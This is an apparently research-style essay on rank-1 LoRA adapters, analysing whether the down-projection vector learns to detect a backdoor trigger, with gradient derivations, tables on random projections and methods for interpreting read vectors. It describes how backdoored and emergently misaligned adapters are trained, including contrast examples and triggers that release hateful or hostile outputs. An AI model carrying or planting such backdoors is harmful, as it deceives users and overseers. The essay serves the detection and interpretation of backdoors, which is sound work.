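# When the down-projection vector of a rank-1 LoRA adapter reveals the trigger: backdoored and emergently misaligned adapters

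## How a rank-1 adapter works, and why its down-projection was expected to stay random

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is widely used to fine-tune large language models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples so that they take on a task, a style or a habit. LoRA leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains only a small add-on, the adapter. Everything the model learns in fine-tuning is therefore stored in the adapter, so the adapter is a natural place to look for it.

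Fine-tuning can also teach a model harmful behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. The output that follows is called the payload. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained models that follow instructions normally after one tag and repeat a hateful sentence after another. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task also behaves badly in areas that the training data never covered. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give hostile advice about everyday life.

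A backdoor is designed with a selection condition, a property of the input that determines whether the trained behaviour appears. The training data for emergent misalignment may not contain such a condition, and whether the adapter learns one anyway is an empirical question. In both cases, it would be useful to identify the condition from the adapter's weights.

### One number and one direction

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, an activation, which it multiplies by one weight matrix after another. Take one such matrix W₀ and an incoming activation x. The layer's output is W₀x without the adapter, and with it

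W₀x + (α/r)BAx.

The matrix A, the down-projection, turns x into r numbers, and the matrix B, the up-projection, turns them back into a vector as long as the layer's output. The rank r is small, and α is a scaling constant that the engineer picks before training. (A is unrelated to the weight matrix named "down_proj" that many models have.) Each adapter is attached to one weight matrix in one layer, called its insertion site. A fine-tuned model can have many adapters, and the models of Masiak and colleagues have between 7 and 196.

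At rank 1 the arithmetic becomes very simple. A is now a single row, the read vector a, and B a single column, the write vector b. The adapter adds

α(a·x)b

to the layer's output. The number a·x is the adapter activation, and the adapter computes it afresh at every token. The direction b is the same at every token of every prompt, so all the input can change is how far the output moves along b, and whether it moves forwards or backwards. In a square layer of width 4,096 the whole adapter consists of 8,192 numbers, beside the nearly 16.8 million of W₀.

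If a·x is close to zero on ordinary text and large on a trigger word, the adapter detects the trigger and changes the activations mainly when it appears, so anyone who could decode the vector a would learn the trigger. If a·x is about the same on all text, the adapter amounts to a constant steering vector, a fixed addition to the activations, and the vector a contains no information about when the behaviour should appear. When such a model still misbehaves only in certain contexts, the rest of the network must be distinguishing those contexts from others.

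### Which directions have a fixed meaning

Decoding a row of A makes sense only if the row means something on its own, and at ranks above 1 it doesn't. Masiak and colleagues set out the argument. Take any invertible r × r matrix M. Then

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA),

so an adapter built from BM⁻¹ and MA changes the model in exactly the same way as one built from B and A. Consider a rank-2 adapter whose update is proportional to (a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂. Replace a₁ by a₁ + a₂ and b₂ by b₂ − b₁, and the update is unchanged for every x. If a₁ was a clean detector of a trigger, the new first row is a blend of that detector with something else, and no test of the model's behaviour could tell the two versions apart. The subspace that the rows of A span together does survive the change. The individual rows don't.

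At rank 1, M is a single non-zero number. Multiplying a by M and dividing b by M is the only way to change the two vectors without changing the adapter's update. The fine-tuned model therefore determines the direction of a, except that a and b can both flip sign. This means the length of a is uninformative without the length of b, and a strongly negative a·x can be as good a detection as a strongly positive one.

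An identifiable direction can still be hard to interpret. A rank-1 adapter's single direction has to represent everything the fine-tuning taught at that site, so it may well respond to several unrelated things. Masiak and colleagues, whose TopKLoRA design removes most of the ambiguity in identifying directions at higher ranks, cite a 2025 result by Ward, Riechers and Shai that rank-1 adapter activations are about as specific to one concept as the neurons in a model's MLP layers, which often respond to several.

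### The random start

Engineers usually fill A with small random numbers and B with zeros, so the product BA is zero and fine-tuning begins from the unaltered model. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) explains that if both matrices start at zero, the gradients are also zero and training changes neither. A could instead start at zero and B at random values, but the usual choice performed better on average in the paper's experiments.

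The read vector a thus starts as a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. The initial value of a·x for each token therefore has no particular relation to triggers, topics or anything else. To reveal a trigger, the vector a has to change direction during training. It can't do so at the first step, because b starts at zero and only b receives a gradient.

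The expectation that a will not turn much afterwards either goes back to *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* by Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on tasks from GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tests, and compared the trained matrices layer by layer. One group of runs used different random seeds on a single task, judging whether two sentences paraphrase each other. A second group used the same initial values on different tasks, and a third varied both. The trained A matrices were similar when they shared initial values, even if the tasks differed, while the B matrices were similar when they shared a task, even if the initial values differed. The similarity measure depends only on the subspaces that the matrices span, so the arbitrary M does not affect it. At rank 1 it would reduce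 to the squared cosine between two read vectors.

A is near-random when it stays close to its random initial value and shows little trace of the task. This happens partly because A usually starts random while B starts at zero. When Zhu and colleagues started A at zero and B at random values instead, the pattern of similarities also reversed, though they hold that the comparison still shows B to be the more important matrix. The reversal makes sense because a matrix that starts at zero has no initial direction, so its final direction must come from training.

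Similar weights are only indirect evidence that A doesn't need training. Zhu and colleagues also tested this directly by freezing A at its random values and training only B. At rank 8, this did not lower the average GLUE score, which was 87.4 compared with 87.2 for ordinary LoRA. Freezing a random B and training only A gave 85.1.

Freezing A at random values can lower accuracy. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps, an image model with a frozen random A of rank 8 reached 79.9% accuracy at the location it was trained on, compared with 87.3% for ordinary LoRA. At one of the unseen locations, it reached 16.6%, compared with 41.4% for ordinary LoRA. Doubling the rank of the frozen version did not close either gap.

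### What a random read vector loses

Why should a random A ever be good enough? Zhu and colleagues answer with a simplified case, a single linear layer. Its inputs x have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which records how the components of x vary together. The ideal change to the weights is some matrix Δ. Freeze A at a matrix Q with orthonormal rows. Their lemma gives the best B to go with it,

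B* = ΔΣQᵀ(QΣQᵀ)⁻¹,

and the error that remains,

Tr[ΔΣΔᵀ] − Tr[QΣΔᵀΔΣQᵀ(QΣQᵀ)⁻¹],

plus a noise term that no adapter can remove. The first trace is the error of the model with no adapter at all, and the second is what training B wins back.

This is ordinary regression, with B predicting the desired output from the r numbers in Qx. Because B* depends on Σ, the up-projection can use any redundancy in the inputs, so little is lost if the directions that Q discards vary together with the ones it keeps. Freezing B instead confines the adapter's output to r directions, and training A cannot restore the others.

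In the special case where Σ has rank r or less, a random A loses nothing. Every input then lies in an r-dimensional subspace, so r random measurements are enough to reconstruct it. For any trained pair A and B, there is therefore another up-projection that produces exactly the same update with the random Q in place of A.

At r = 1, this condition requires all the inputs to the layer to lie on a single line, so that they differ in only one number. Activations in a language model vary with the word, its neighbours, the topic, the grammar and much else, so the condition almost never holds. Yin, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2025), in *IPA*, raise the same concern about LoRA in general, that a random projection risks discarding information the task needs when the inputs span more dimensions than the bottleneck.

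The lemma also shows how much a rank-1 adapter can lose by freezing its read vector. Suppose the ideal change has rank 1, with read vector p, but training uses a frozen read vector q. Working out the traces shows that the adapter removes a share of the removable error equal to the squared correlation, across inputs, between q·x and p·x. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, a random q in 4,096 dimensions would remove about 1/4,096 of that error on average. Real activations are far more redundant, so the true share may be much larger, but it still depends entirely on how well q·x happens to track p·x.

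### Evidence since 2024

Later work has mostly confirmed that A stays near its initial value. In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on classification and on summarisation. They found that the A matrices were very similar when the runs shared a seed but had little in common when the seeds differed, even on the same task. They were checking the premise behind some systems with several adapters, whose designers had noticed that A matrices from different tasks look alike, took this for shared knowledge, and had the tasks share one A.

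Ban and Ji also compared A early and late in training. The subspace it spans hardly moved, and B accounted for nearly all the change in direction. One of their measures splits each column of a matrix into a length and a direction. In a rank-1 A, each column is a single number whose "direction" is just its sign, so the read vector could rotate a good deal and the measure would show only changes in length. Comparing subspaces avoids this problem.

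Yin and colleagues found the same thing over a wider range of tasks. They trained adapters for Flan-T5, another language model, on 27 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with the same initial A each time and only a few examples per task. The trained A matrices stayed close to that initial value and differed little between tasks. The B matrices for related tasks clustered clearly, in nearly the same groups that full fine-tuning produces.

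Even a small change in A could have a large effect on the adapter's output if it points along directions in which the inputs are large. *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liao and Yu, 2026) provides a way to check this by splitting the output into the part B produces from the initial random A and the part it produces from the learned change in A. In Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3-8B, fine-tuned from the usual initialization, the first part was larger, so most of what these adapters contributed still passed through the random projection they started with.

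Yet the same experiments suggest that the random part of A dominates because of the usual training setup, not because LoRA requires it. When Liao and Yu shrank the initial values of A, so that their variance fell with the square of the layer's width instead of with the width itself, the learned part dominated. The models performed no worse. With the best scaling constant for each initialization, the 8B model reached 77.5% on arithmetic with the smaller initial values and 76.4% with the usual ones. In their analysis, the random part grows in proportion to the number of training steps and the learned part grows with the square of that number, which would make a near-random A partly a product of short training. That result assumes that updates to A stay aligned with the inputs, which they say does not generally hold when training averages over batches of examples. Their experiments also covered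 only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

An untrained A should hurt most at very low rank, but Zhu and colleagues' freezing experiments began at rank 8. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026), in *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, went down to rank 1. They set one matrix to directions taken from the pretrained weights, froze it, and trained the other. With short training at ranks 1 to 8, freezing A beat freezing B on both of their main tasks. On one of these, the multiple-choice science benchmark OpenBookQA, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 42.2%. A rank-1 adapter with A frozen raised this to 53.5%, while a rank-2 adapter with B frozen reached only 44.65%. At rank 2, freezing A also beat freezing B when the frozen A was random.

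A rank-1 adapter can evidently learn something useful even when its read vector is never trained. Training A does help a little. On the second main task, which asks Llama-3.2-1B to produce a fixed JSON structure, a rank-2 adapter with A frozen scored 77.08% or 78.32%, depending on the directions chosen, while an ordinary LoRA with fewer trainable parameters scored 80.07%. The advantage of freezing A over freezing B also narrows above rank 8 in most of the settings tested, and on OpenBookQA at rank 2 it had disappeared by the end of a run four times as long.

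### A task that requires holding back

In the JSON task, every training example calls for the new format, so an adapter can succeed by pushing the model towards JSON on any input. The other tasks are more varied, but none of them penalizes the adapter for being active on the wrong prompt. Training this way puts little pressure on a rank-1 adapter to be selective, so a read vector with no particular meaning may work well enough.

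A backdoored model, however, must produce the payload when the trigger is present and behave normally when it is absent, perhaps on prompts that are otherwise identical. In terms of the lemma, the ideal p·x now signals whether the trigger is present, and there is no reason to expect a random q·x to track it. Either the read vector changes direction during training, or later layers must pick up whatever faint difference the adapter passes on.

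Two papers from 2026 report that the down-projection can carry such a signal. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes unusually large spikes in the down-projection's output at a few token positions when a prompt contains the trigger. For *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues trained 48 rank-1 backdoored adapters and had a second model write texts that strongly activate the down-projection vector. When the trigger was a word with a theme, such as "Norway" or "violin", 69% of the texts named it, counting only the better of the vector's two signs for each adapter. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the texts named it, although those adapters responded to their own code on 95.3% of test prompts and only rarely to any other code.

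So a read vector can point at a trigger, though the work on ordinary tasks gives little reason to expect this. An adapter can also distinguish its trigger perfectly well while its read vector is hard to decode this way. What must differ in the data, the task or the model for A to encode a selection condition?

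## How training turns a random read vector into a detector

Much of the answer follows from the way gradient descent changes the two vectors of a rank-1 adapter. Write s for the scaling constant, so that the adapter adds s(a·x)b to the layer's output. For each token t in a training batch, let x_t be the activation that enters the layer. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, which is the direction in which a small change to that output would raise the loss fastest. The chain rule then gives

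gradient for b = s Σ (a·x_t) g_t

gradient for a = s Σ (b·g_t) x_t

where both sums run over the tokens of the batch. He and Fan (2026), in *LoRA-GA²*, give the same pair in matrix form for any rank. At each step, training subtracts these gradients, multiplied by the learning rate η.

So training changes a only by adding and subtracting activations. An activation gets a large weight when moving the output along b at its token would change the loss a lot, and the sign of b·g_t determines whether training adds or subtracts it. What the read vector comes to detect depends on the activations in these sums. The argument below is a derivation for a single adapter under plain gradient descent, not a measurement of any trained model.

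### The first steps

The write vector b starts at zero, so b·g_t is also zero and the read vector a does not move on the first step. Let G = Σ g_t x_tᵀ be the gradient that full fine-tuning would apply to W₀, and let a₀ be the random initial read vector. After one step, b equals −ηsGa₀, a scaled product of the full gradient and a random vector. G does not depend on a₀ because the adapter has not yet affected the model. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) also relies on this fact in its first-step analysis.

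On the second step a receives its first non-zero gradient. If the second batch resembles the first, G is about the same, and the new read vector is

a₀ + η²s²GᵀGa₀.

Multiplying by GᵀG stretches a₀ most in the input direction where the full gradient is largest. Repeating this multiplication is power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's dominant direction. The read vector starts to turn towards that direction, but slowly, because its change is proportional to η² while the change in b is proportional to η. It keeps the random sign that a₀ had along that direction, so the sign of the finished read vector is arbitrary.

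*Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (Malekmohammadi, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats A as a random perturbation rather than a store of knowledge because A moves slowly. It shows that LoRA with a frozen A is equivalent to full fine-tuning with s²GAᵀA in place of G, and that ordinary LoRA differs from this only by terms of order η³. The exponent follows from the derivation above, since a change of order η² in the read vector a is multiplied by a write vector of order η. But the bound is most informative for a short run of small steps. Power iteration compounds over a longer run, and the neglected term is the one that could turn the read vector into a detector.

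Simplified models suggest that training can turn a random read vector into a detector. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) analyses LoRA on matrix factorization and finds an early phase in which the adapter's weights align. Smaller initial values made this phase longer and the alignment better. In the attention model of *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026), a rank-one adapter can learn a planted direction once the number of training samples is proportional to the dimension. This result doesn't tell us how many examples a real model would need, but it does mean that a random start doesn't by itself prevent the adapter from learning the direction.

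### What the contrast examples subtract

Suppose that producing the payload requires the layer's output to move along some direction p. On triggered examples the gradient g_t points roughly along −p, at least at the tokens where the change would help. Once b points along p, each step adds the activations of those tokens to a. (If b points along −p, every sign flips and the adapter does the same thing.)

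The contrast examples contribute almost nothing at first, since the model already behaves normally on them. That changes when the adapter becomes active on clean tokens and starts to write the payload there too. The loss on the contrast examples rises, g_t at those tokens points along +p, and training begins to subtract their activations from a. The net push on a is then proportional to

c₁ × (mean triggered activation) − c₀ × (mean clean activation),

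where c₁ grows with the remaining error on triggered examples and c₀ with the leakage onto clean ones. When the two are equal, a moves exactly along the difference between the means, and everything the two groups have in common cancels out.

In a simple example, clean activations have length 20 along one shared direction, and triggered activations are the same except for an extra 2 along a perpendicular direction. A read vector equal to the triggered activation gives an adapter activation of 404 on triggered inputs and 400 on clean ones. A read vector equal to the triggered activation minus the clean one gives 4 and 0. Only the second read vector is useful as a detector, and nothing in training moves the adapter towards it without contrast examples.

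If every training example shows the behaviour, b·g_t has the same sign nearly everywhere and a moves towards the mean activation. The adapter's gate is then nearly constant, as in the 404-to-400 case, and b acts as a constant steering vector. Training a backdoor on triggered examples alone would have the same result.

*TokenScanner* (2026) derives a related result for adapters of text-to-image models. Because the trigger token recurs throughout the poisoned data, the updates accumulate along its average embedding, and the adapter's response to any other token depends on how closely that token's embedding aligns with this average. Without contrast, the adapter should therefore also respond to tokens that share a large component with the trigger.

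The shared component can be large in full fine-tuning, where the update to W₀ is a sum of the same products g_t x_tᵀ with no bottleneck. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes in early layers act on it. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the raw score measured was unrelated to any backdoor. After Khilar standardized each token's score against a set of clean fine-tunes, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values still left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so training can evidently leave a trace of the trigger in weights that the backdoor does not need.

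Contrast examples also remove only the features they contain. If the clean prompts also differ from the triggered ones in topic or format, the difference between the means includes those features, and the read vector a may detect them instead of the trigger. Near-miss triggers require a much more specific detector. De Schamphelaere and colleagues included both ordinary sentences and near-misses in the training data for their 48 rank-1 adapters, and the derivation predicts a specific detector under these conditions.

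The read vector a also depends on which tokens supply the activations. If the adapter helps produce the payload by writing at the trigger itself, a moves towards the trigger word's activation. The adapter can also write at a later token, where attention has already brought in the information that a trigger appeared earlier. The read vector would then represent something like "the trigger has occurred", which need not resemble the trigger word.

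Training does not guarantee that a becomes a detector, because the gradient on a depends on the loss and fades once the loss is low, however the model achieved that. If the adapter's write has little effect on later layers for clean prompts, c₀ stays near zero and training does not push a to drop the component that the two groups of prompts share.

### What Adam changes

Most fine-tuning uses the optimizer Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's usual size. *Stable-LoRA* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) approximates this by keeping only the sign of each coordinate. For a single token, the raw gradient for a is a multiple of x, so the update under this approximation is a multiple of the sign pattern of x.

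If the coordinates of x follow a bell curve, the sign pattern has a cosine of about 0.8 with x, so replacing x with its signs changes the direction little. The cosine is lower when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. With triggered and contrast examples together, Adam pushes a along the difference between their means, but flattened, so that a coordinate in which the two groups barely differ moves as far as one in which they differ greatly, provided the sign of the difference is steady from batch to batch. Where the sign keeps changing, the steps largely cancel. Real batches are less regular than this, and Liao and Yu found that the alignment between A's updates and its inputs varied with the module and the stage of training.

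Adam also removes the slow start. The first gradient for a is still zero, so the first step does not change a's direction, although the weight decay in AdamW may shorten it slightly. The second gradient is tiny, but Adam rescales it. With the usual settings, each coordinate of a then moves by about three-quarters of the learning rate, unless its gradient is so small that Adam's stabilizing constant dominates. The argument from η² and η³ therefore does not carry over to Adam or to AdamW, the variant Malekmohammadi and colleagues themselves used in their experiments. Under Adam, a may seem to barely change mainly because it starts out long, whereas b starts at zero.

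### How much a random projection keeps

Even if training does not rotate the read vector a at all, it picks up a little of the difference between triggered and clean inputs by chance. The amount depends on the rank.

We define the separation of the two groups as the distance between their means divided by the spread within each group, and assume isotropic noise, meaning that the activations within a group vary equally in all d directions. *LoRA-FA* (2023), which proposes freezing a random A to save memory, uses the fact that a random subspace of r dimensions captures on average a share r/d of the squared length of any vector. A random A of rank r therefore shrinks the distance between the means to about √(r/d) of its original value but leaves the noise along each remaining direction unchanged, so the separation shrinks by the same proportion.

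For a layer of width 5,120 and a full separation of 10, this gives the values below. The error rates assume bell-shaped noise, equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, and the best possible threshold.

| Rank of the random A | Separation that remains | Inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 47% |
| 32 | 0.79 | 35% |
| 512 | 3.2 | 6% |
| No projection | 10 | fewer than 1 in a million |

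With a random read vector at rank 1, the adapter can barely detect a trigger that is obvious in the full activation. Later layers cannot fix this by amplifying the adapter's output, because that would amplify the noise too. At rank 512, the random projection already separates the groups fairly well, so training B alone can produce a usable detector. The pressure on A to change should therefore be greatest at rank 1 and weaken as the rank grows.

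The same rule applies to the gradients. Malekmohammadi and colleagues calculate that, with a frozen random A, the full gradient has a signal-to-noise ratio of r/(d+1), about 1 in 5,000 at rank 1 for this width. This ratio compares squared lengths, so the ratio of the lengths themselves is its square root, which is almost exactly √(r/d).

Real activations are anisotropic, meaning they vary far more in some directions than in others, and this can change the numbers a lot. If the trigger shifts activations along a principal direction of the noise, a typical random vector at rank 1 keeps a fraction of the separation equal to the square root of that direction's share of the total variance. With isotropic noise, the share is 1/5,120, which gives the earlier 0.14. If the direction held 1% of the variance, the random vector would keep a tenth of the separation, or 1.0. If the direction had a tenth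 of the average variance, only 0.04 would remain. At higher ranks, B can also combine the rows of A to cancel the highest-variance noise, and the separation may then grow faster than √r.

Anisotropy affects the trained read vector as well. The difference between the means is the best detector only when the noise is isotropic. Otherwise, the best detector is Σ⁻¹ times that difference, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group, because this downweights noisy directions. Training should move a toward this detector, since clean tokens that activate the adapter by accident produce gradients that reduce their activation. A well-trained detector might therefore point in a somewhat different direction from the trigger's activation.

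### Why closeness to the start can mislead

At rank 1, training can put a good deal of information about the trigger into the read vector A while leaving A close to its initial value. That closeness is usually taken as evidence that A stays near-random.

By default, the widely used PEFT library draws each entry of a uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, which gives a length of about 0.577 at any width. With d = 5,120, the typical component of this vector along any given direction is 0.008. Now let training add a component of 0.1 along the trigger direction. The cosine between the trained vector and its initial value is

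0.577 / √(0.577² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.985,

and the squared cosine, to which the comparison by Zhu and colleagues would reduce here, is 0.97. By either measure a has hardly moved. But the learned component is about 12 times the typical random one. In the isotropic example, the separation rises from 0.14 to 1.7, and the error rate falls from 47% to about 20%.

This takes very little training. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a sign-like Adam step moves a by about 0.007 in total. If the sign pattern stayed the same and the trigger direction were spread evenly over the coordinates, 14 steps would add the full 0.1.

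The cosine also depends heavily on the initial length of a. The next table pairs the same learned component with three different starting points. According to Malekmohammadi and colleagues, PEFT's Gaussian option gives the entries a standard deviation of 1/r, which is 1 at rank 1. The smaller start follows Liao and Yu, who divide the entries by a further factor of √d.

| Initial values of a | Initial length | Cosine with the start after training | Learned component relative to a typical random one |
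|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian option | 71.6 | 0.999999 | 0.1 times |
| PEFT default | 0.577 | 0.985 | 12 times |
| Smaller start | 0.008 | 0.08 | about 890 times |

Training has added the same vector in every row. Comparing the trained vector with the trigger direction would be more informative than taking its cosine with the initial vector. The difference between the trained and initial vectors would also be more informative, if the initial vector is available, because in this idealized case that difference is exactly the trigger direction.

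The opposite mistake is possible when A does not start at random. He and Fan first run 64 probing steps, collect the gradients, and start A along their leading input directions. If the data contained a backdoor, a rank-1 adapter initialized this way could have the trigger in its read vector before the main training begins. The read vector could then stay close to its initial value even though it is far from random.

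### Experiments that freeze or track A

If the derivation is right, freezing a at a random value should hurt performance only a little on ordinary tasks and much more on a backdoor with contrast examples. With a frozen, a step on b that corrects the output at a triggered token also changes the output at every clean token in the same direction. The size of this side effect relative to the intended change is the ratio of the clean token's adapter activation to the triggered token's. For a random a and activations with a large shared component, the ratio is close to 1, so the payload spreads to clean prompts at almost full strength. *HRP* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a simplified setting, where training one factor while the other stays random leads to a random rank-r approximation of the target instead of the best one. This hurts most when the target itself has low rank, as a detector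 for a single trigger does.

The available experiments mostly test the prediction on tasks with no contrast examples, where freezing A should do little harm. At rank 2, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth found that adapters with A frozen on directions from the pretrained weights scored 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points lower than an ordinary LoRA of about the same size as their frozen-B adapters. These differences are small, as predicted, and only one of the four was clearly distinguishable from zero.

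In a further test on the JSON task, they froze A on the input directions that a fully trained adapter had ended with, and this gained 3.85 points over the pretrained directions. Directions taken from the first gradient gained only 0.96 points, which could have been chance. One control check failed, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that useful read directions exist and that training finds them only after the first step. They also compared the leading gradient directions at the start and end of training on OpenBookQA, on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The input side scored 0.415 and the output side 0.108. A read vector can turn steadily only if its gradients keep pointing the same way, and the input-side gradients were at least more consistent than the output-side ones.

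Freezing A hurt performance on test sentences with two named entities, which never appeared in the JSON training data. On these sentences, an adapter with A frozen on the leading pretrained directions got the format right 4.9% of the time, compared with 33.8% for one with B frozen and A trained. This single descriptive comparison is weak evidence that ordinary test scores may not show what a trained A contributes.

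In the same paper, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth used the one-layer regression analysis of Zhu and colleagues to predict how much better freezing A would be than freezing B. Across 40 configurations, the prediction correlated negatively with the measured advantage. This is a reason to distrust derivations like the one above. The gradient formulas are exact for any network, but the steps from them to a detector rely on similar simplifications.

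Malekmohammadi and colleagues compared frozen and trained A matrices in federated learning, where many clients train on their own data and a server merges the results. Both methods drew a new random A for every round. On GLUE tasks with 40 clients and very uneven data, average accuracy was 78.4% with A frozen and 78.3% with A trained. With more even data, it was 81.9% with A frozen and 82.2% with A trained. Training A made no real difference, but each A lasted only 20 steps and the ranks ran from 4 to 128, so the experiment is weak evidence about a long run at rank 1.

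Wu and colleagues tracked both matrices while training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The entries of B stayed smaller on average than those of A but grew faster. These averages don't measure whether A changed direction. Wu and colleagues also proposed shrinking A during the earliest steps until its entries are on average no larger than those of B, and this method consistently outperformed ordinary AdamW. Shrinking removes A's random starting values and keeps the later updates, so the read vector of a rank-1 adapter trained this way should be easier to decode.

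None of these experiments includes a trigger. A direct test would train the same rank-1 backdoor with the read vector either trainable or frozen at its random value, each with and without contrast examples, and measure how often the payload appears on clean prompts. According to the derivation, freezing the read vector should cause the most leakage when contrast examples are present and the rest of the model does not easily separate triggered prompts from clean ones.

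## How to find out what a read vector responds to

The derivation only predicts what a read vector should detect, so we have to measure what a particular one responds to. The usual method is to run a lot of text through the model and look for the places where the adapter activation a·x is unusually high or low.

### From recorded activations to a tested description

The first step is to record a·x at every token of a corpus. If the model has a single adapter, the original model can be used, since the adapter doesn't change anything before its insertion site and x is therefore the same. If there are many adapters, the fine-tuned model is needed, because earlier adapters change the activations that later ones receive. It also helps to skip the start of each passage, because in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the vectors that adapters added at very early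 tokens sometimes spiked in size.

The mean and spread of a·x are worth checking before reading any of the text. If a·x is nearly constant, as in the 404-to-400 example, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring passages in a corpus will differ by only about 1%.

The next step is to collect the contexts around both the highest and the lowest values, because the sign of the read vector is arbitrary and the trigger may be at either end. The 69% that De Schamphelaere and colleagues reported for word triggers counts only the better sign, which they picked knowing the trigger. Pooling both signs gives 35%, so nearly all the successful texts came from one end. Someone who doesn't know the trigger would get two descriptions and have to test both.

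A person or a language model then reads the contexts, with the high-scoring tokens marked, and describes what they have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated this for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at any token. They showed a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. Descriptions based only on the excerpts that activated the feature most strongly were too narrow. These descriptions ruled out non-activating text well but missed much of the text that activated the feature weakly. Excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths gave broader descriptions, sometimes too broad to be useful.

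This problem is worse for a rank-1 adapter because a·x is almost never zero, whereas a sparse autoencoder's feature is zero at most tokens. The adapter therefore writes something at nearly every token. If a·x followed a bell curve around zero, the 64 tokens with the highest values out of 10 million would account for only about 0.01% of the sum of its squares. An accurate description of those 64 contexts could still cover almost none of what the adapter does. A clean trigger detector should instead have a few values far outside the bell curve.

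The last step is to test the description on text that wasn't used to write it. In a test that Paulo and colleagues call detection, a second language model uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. In another, called fuzzing, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made detection harder by including passages that activate a feature too weakly to cross its threshold. They also scored features with descriptions of other features. Accuracy was 0.810 with the right description and 0.504 with the wrong one, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A rank-1 adapter has no built-in threshold, so the tester has to choose one, such as the top 1% of values, before seeing the results.

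A single score for a single vector isn't very reliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly on different random samples of text. Average scores were mostly stable, but the scores of individual features were not. Lasting differences between features explained only 18% of the variance in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other. A study of thousands of features can average out this noise, but a rank-1 adapter at one site has only one read vector, so the test needs repeating on several samples and preferably several corpora.

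### 448 read vectors in a reasoning model

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, applied the first part of this procedure on a large scale. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning problems with worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long chains of thought. They attached a rank-1 adapter to each of the seven weight matrices in every layer, four in attention and three in the MLP. This gives 448 adapters, each with one activation per token. Together the adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

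They recovered most of what full fine-tuning gained:

| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores amount to 7, 15 and 18 problems out of 30, so the 73% is only a rough figure.

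Ward and colleagues then recorded every adapter activation over the whole training set and took the top 64 contexts for each. GPT-5-mini described each activation in at most ten words and, in the same reply, judged whether it was monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one clear thing. For comparison, they did the same for the first 60 neurons of each MLP layer in the original model. The adapter activations were monosemantic about as often as the neurons, but they responded more often to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning. One example they picked out responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they begin to reconsider a step. Another responded to the numbers that mark positions in molecule names.

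The judge rated 22% of the adapter activations cleanly monosemantic. Ward and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 activations together. This gave about 2,000 usable features, and the judge rated 62% of them cleanly monosemantic. So combinations of adapter activations look more specific than single ones. But each feature can depend on read vectors from all over the network, so a monosemantic feature doesn't mean that any one read vector is monosemantic.

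They also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to see whether its output changes as expected. The results were inconclusive. Steering had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal activation size, where the model tended to backtrack, repeatedly writing "Wait". That is so far outside the adapters' working range that the results are weak evidence of what the adapters do in normal use.

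The 22% is hard to interpret because the judge rated each description on the same contexts it had just described, all of which came from the training set of reasoning problems. Ward and colleagues compared the adapters only with neurons, so we don't know whether a random vector would have scored lower.

### Random vectors have activating text too

Ranking the passages of a corpus by v·x gives a top ten for any vector v. Passages with similar meanings or structures tend to have similar activations, so if one scores very high, its neighbours probably do too, and the top ten are likely to come from one or two clusters. A reader will find something these passages share, even if v is random and the model doesn't use it.

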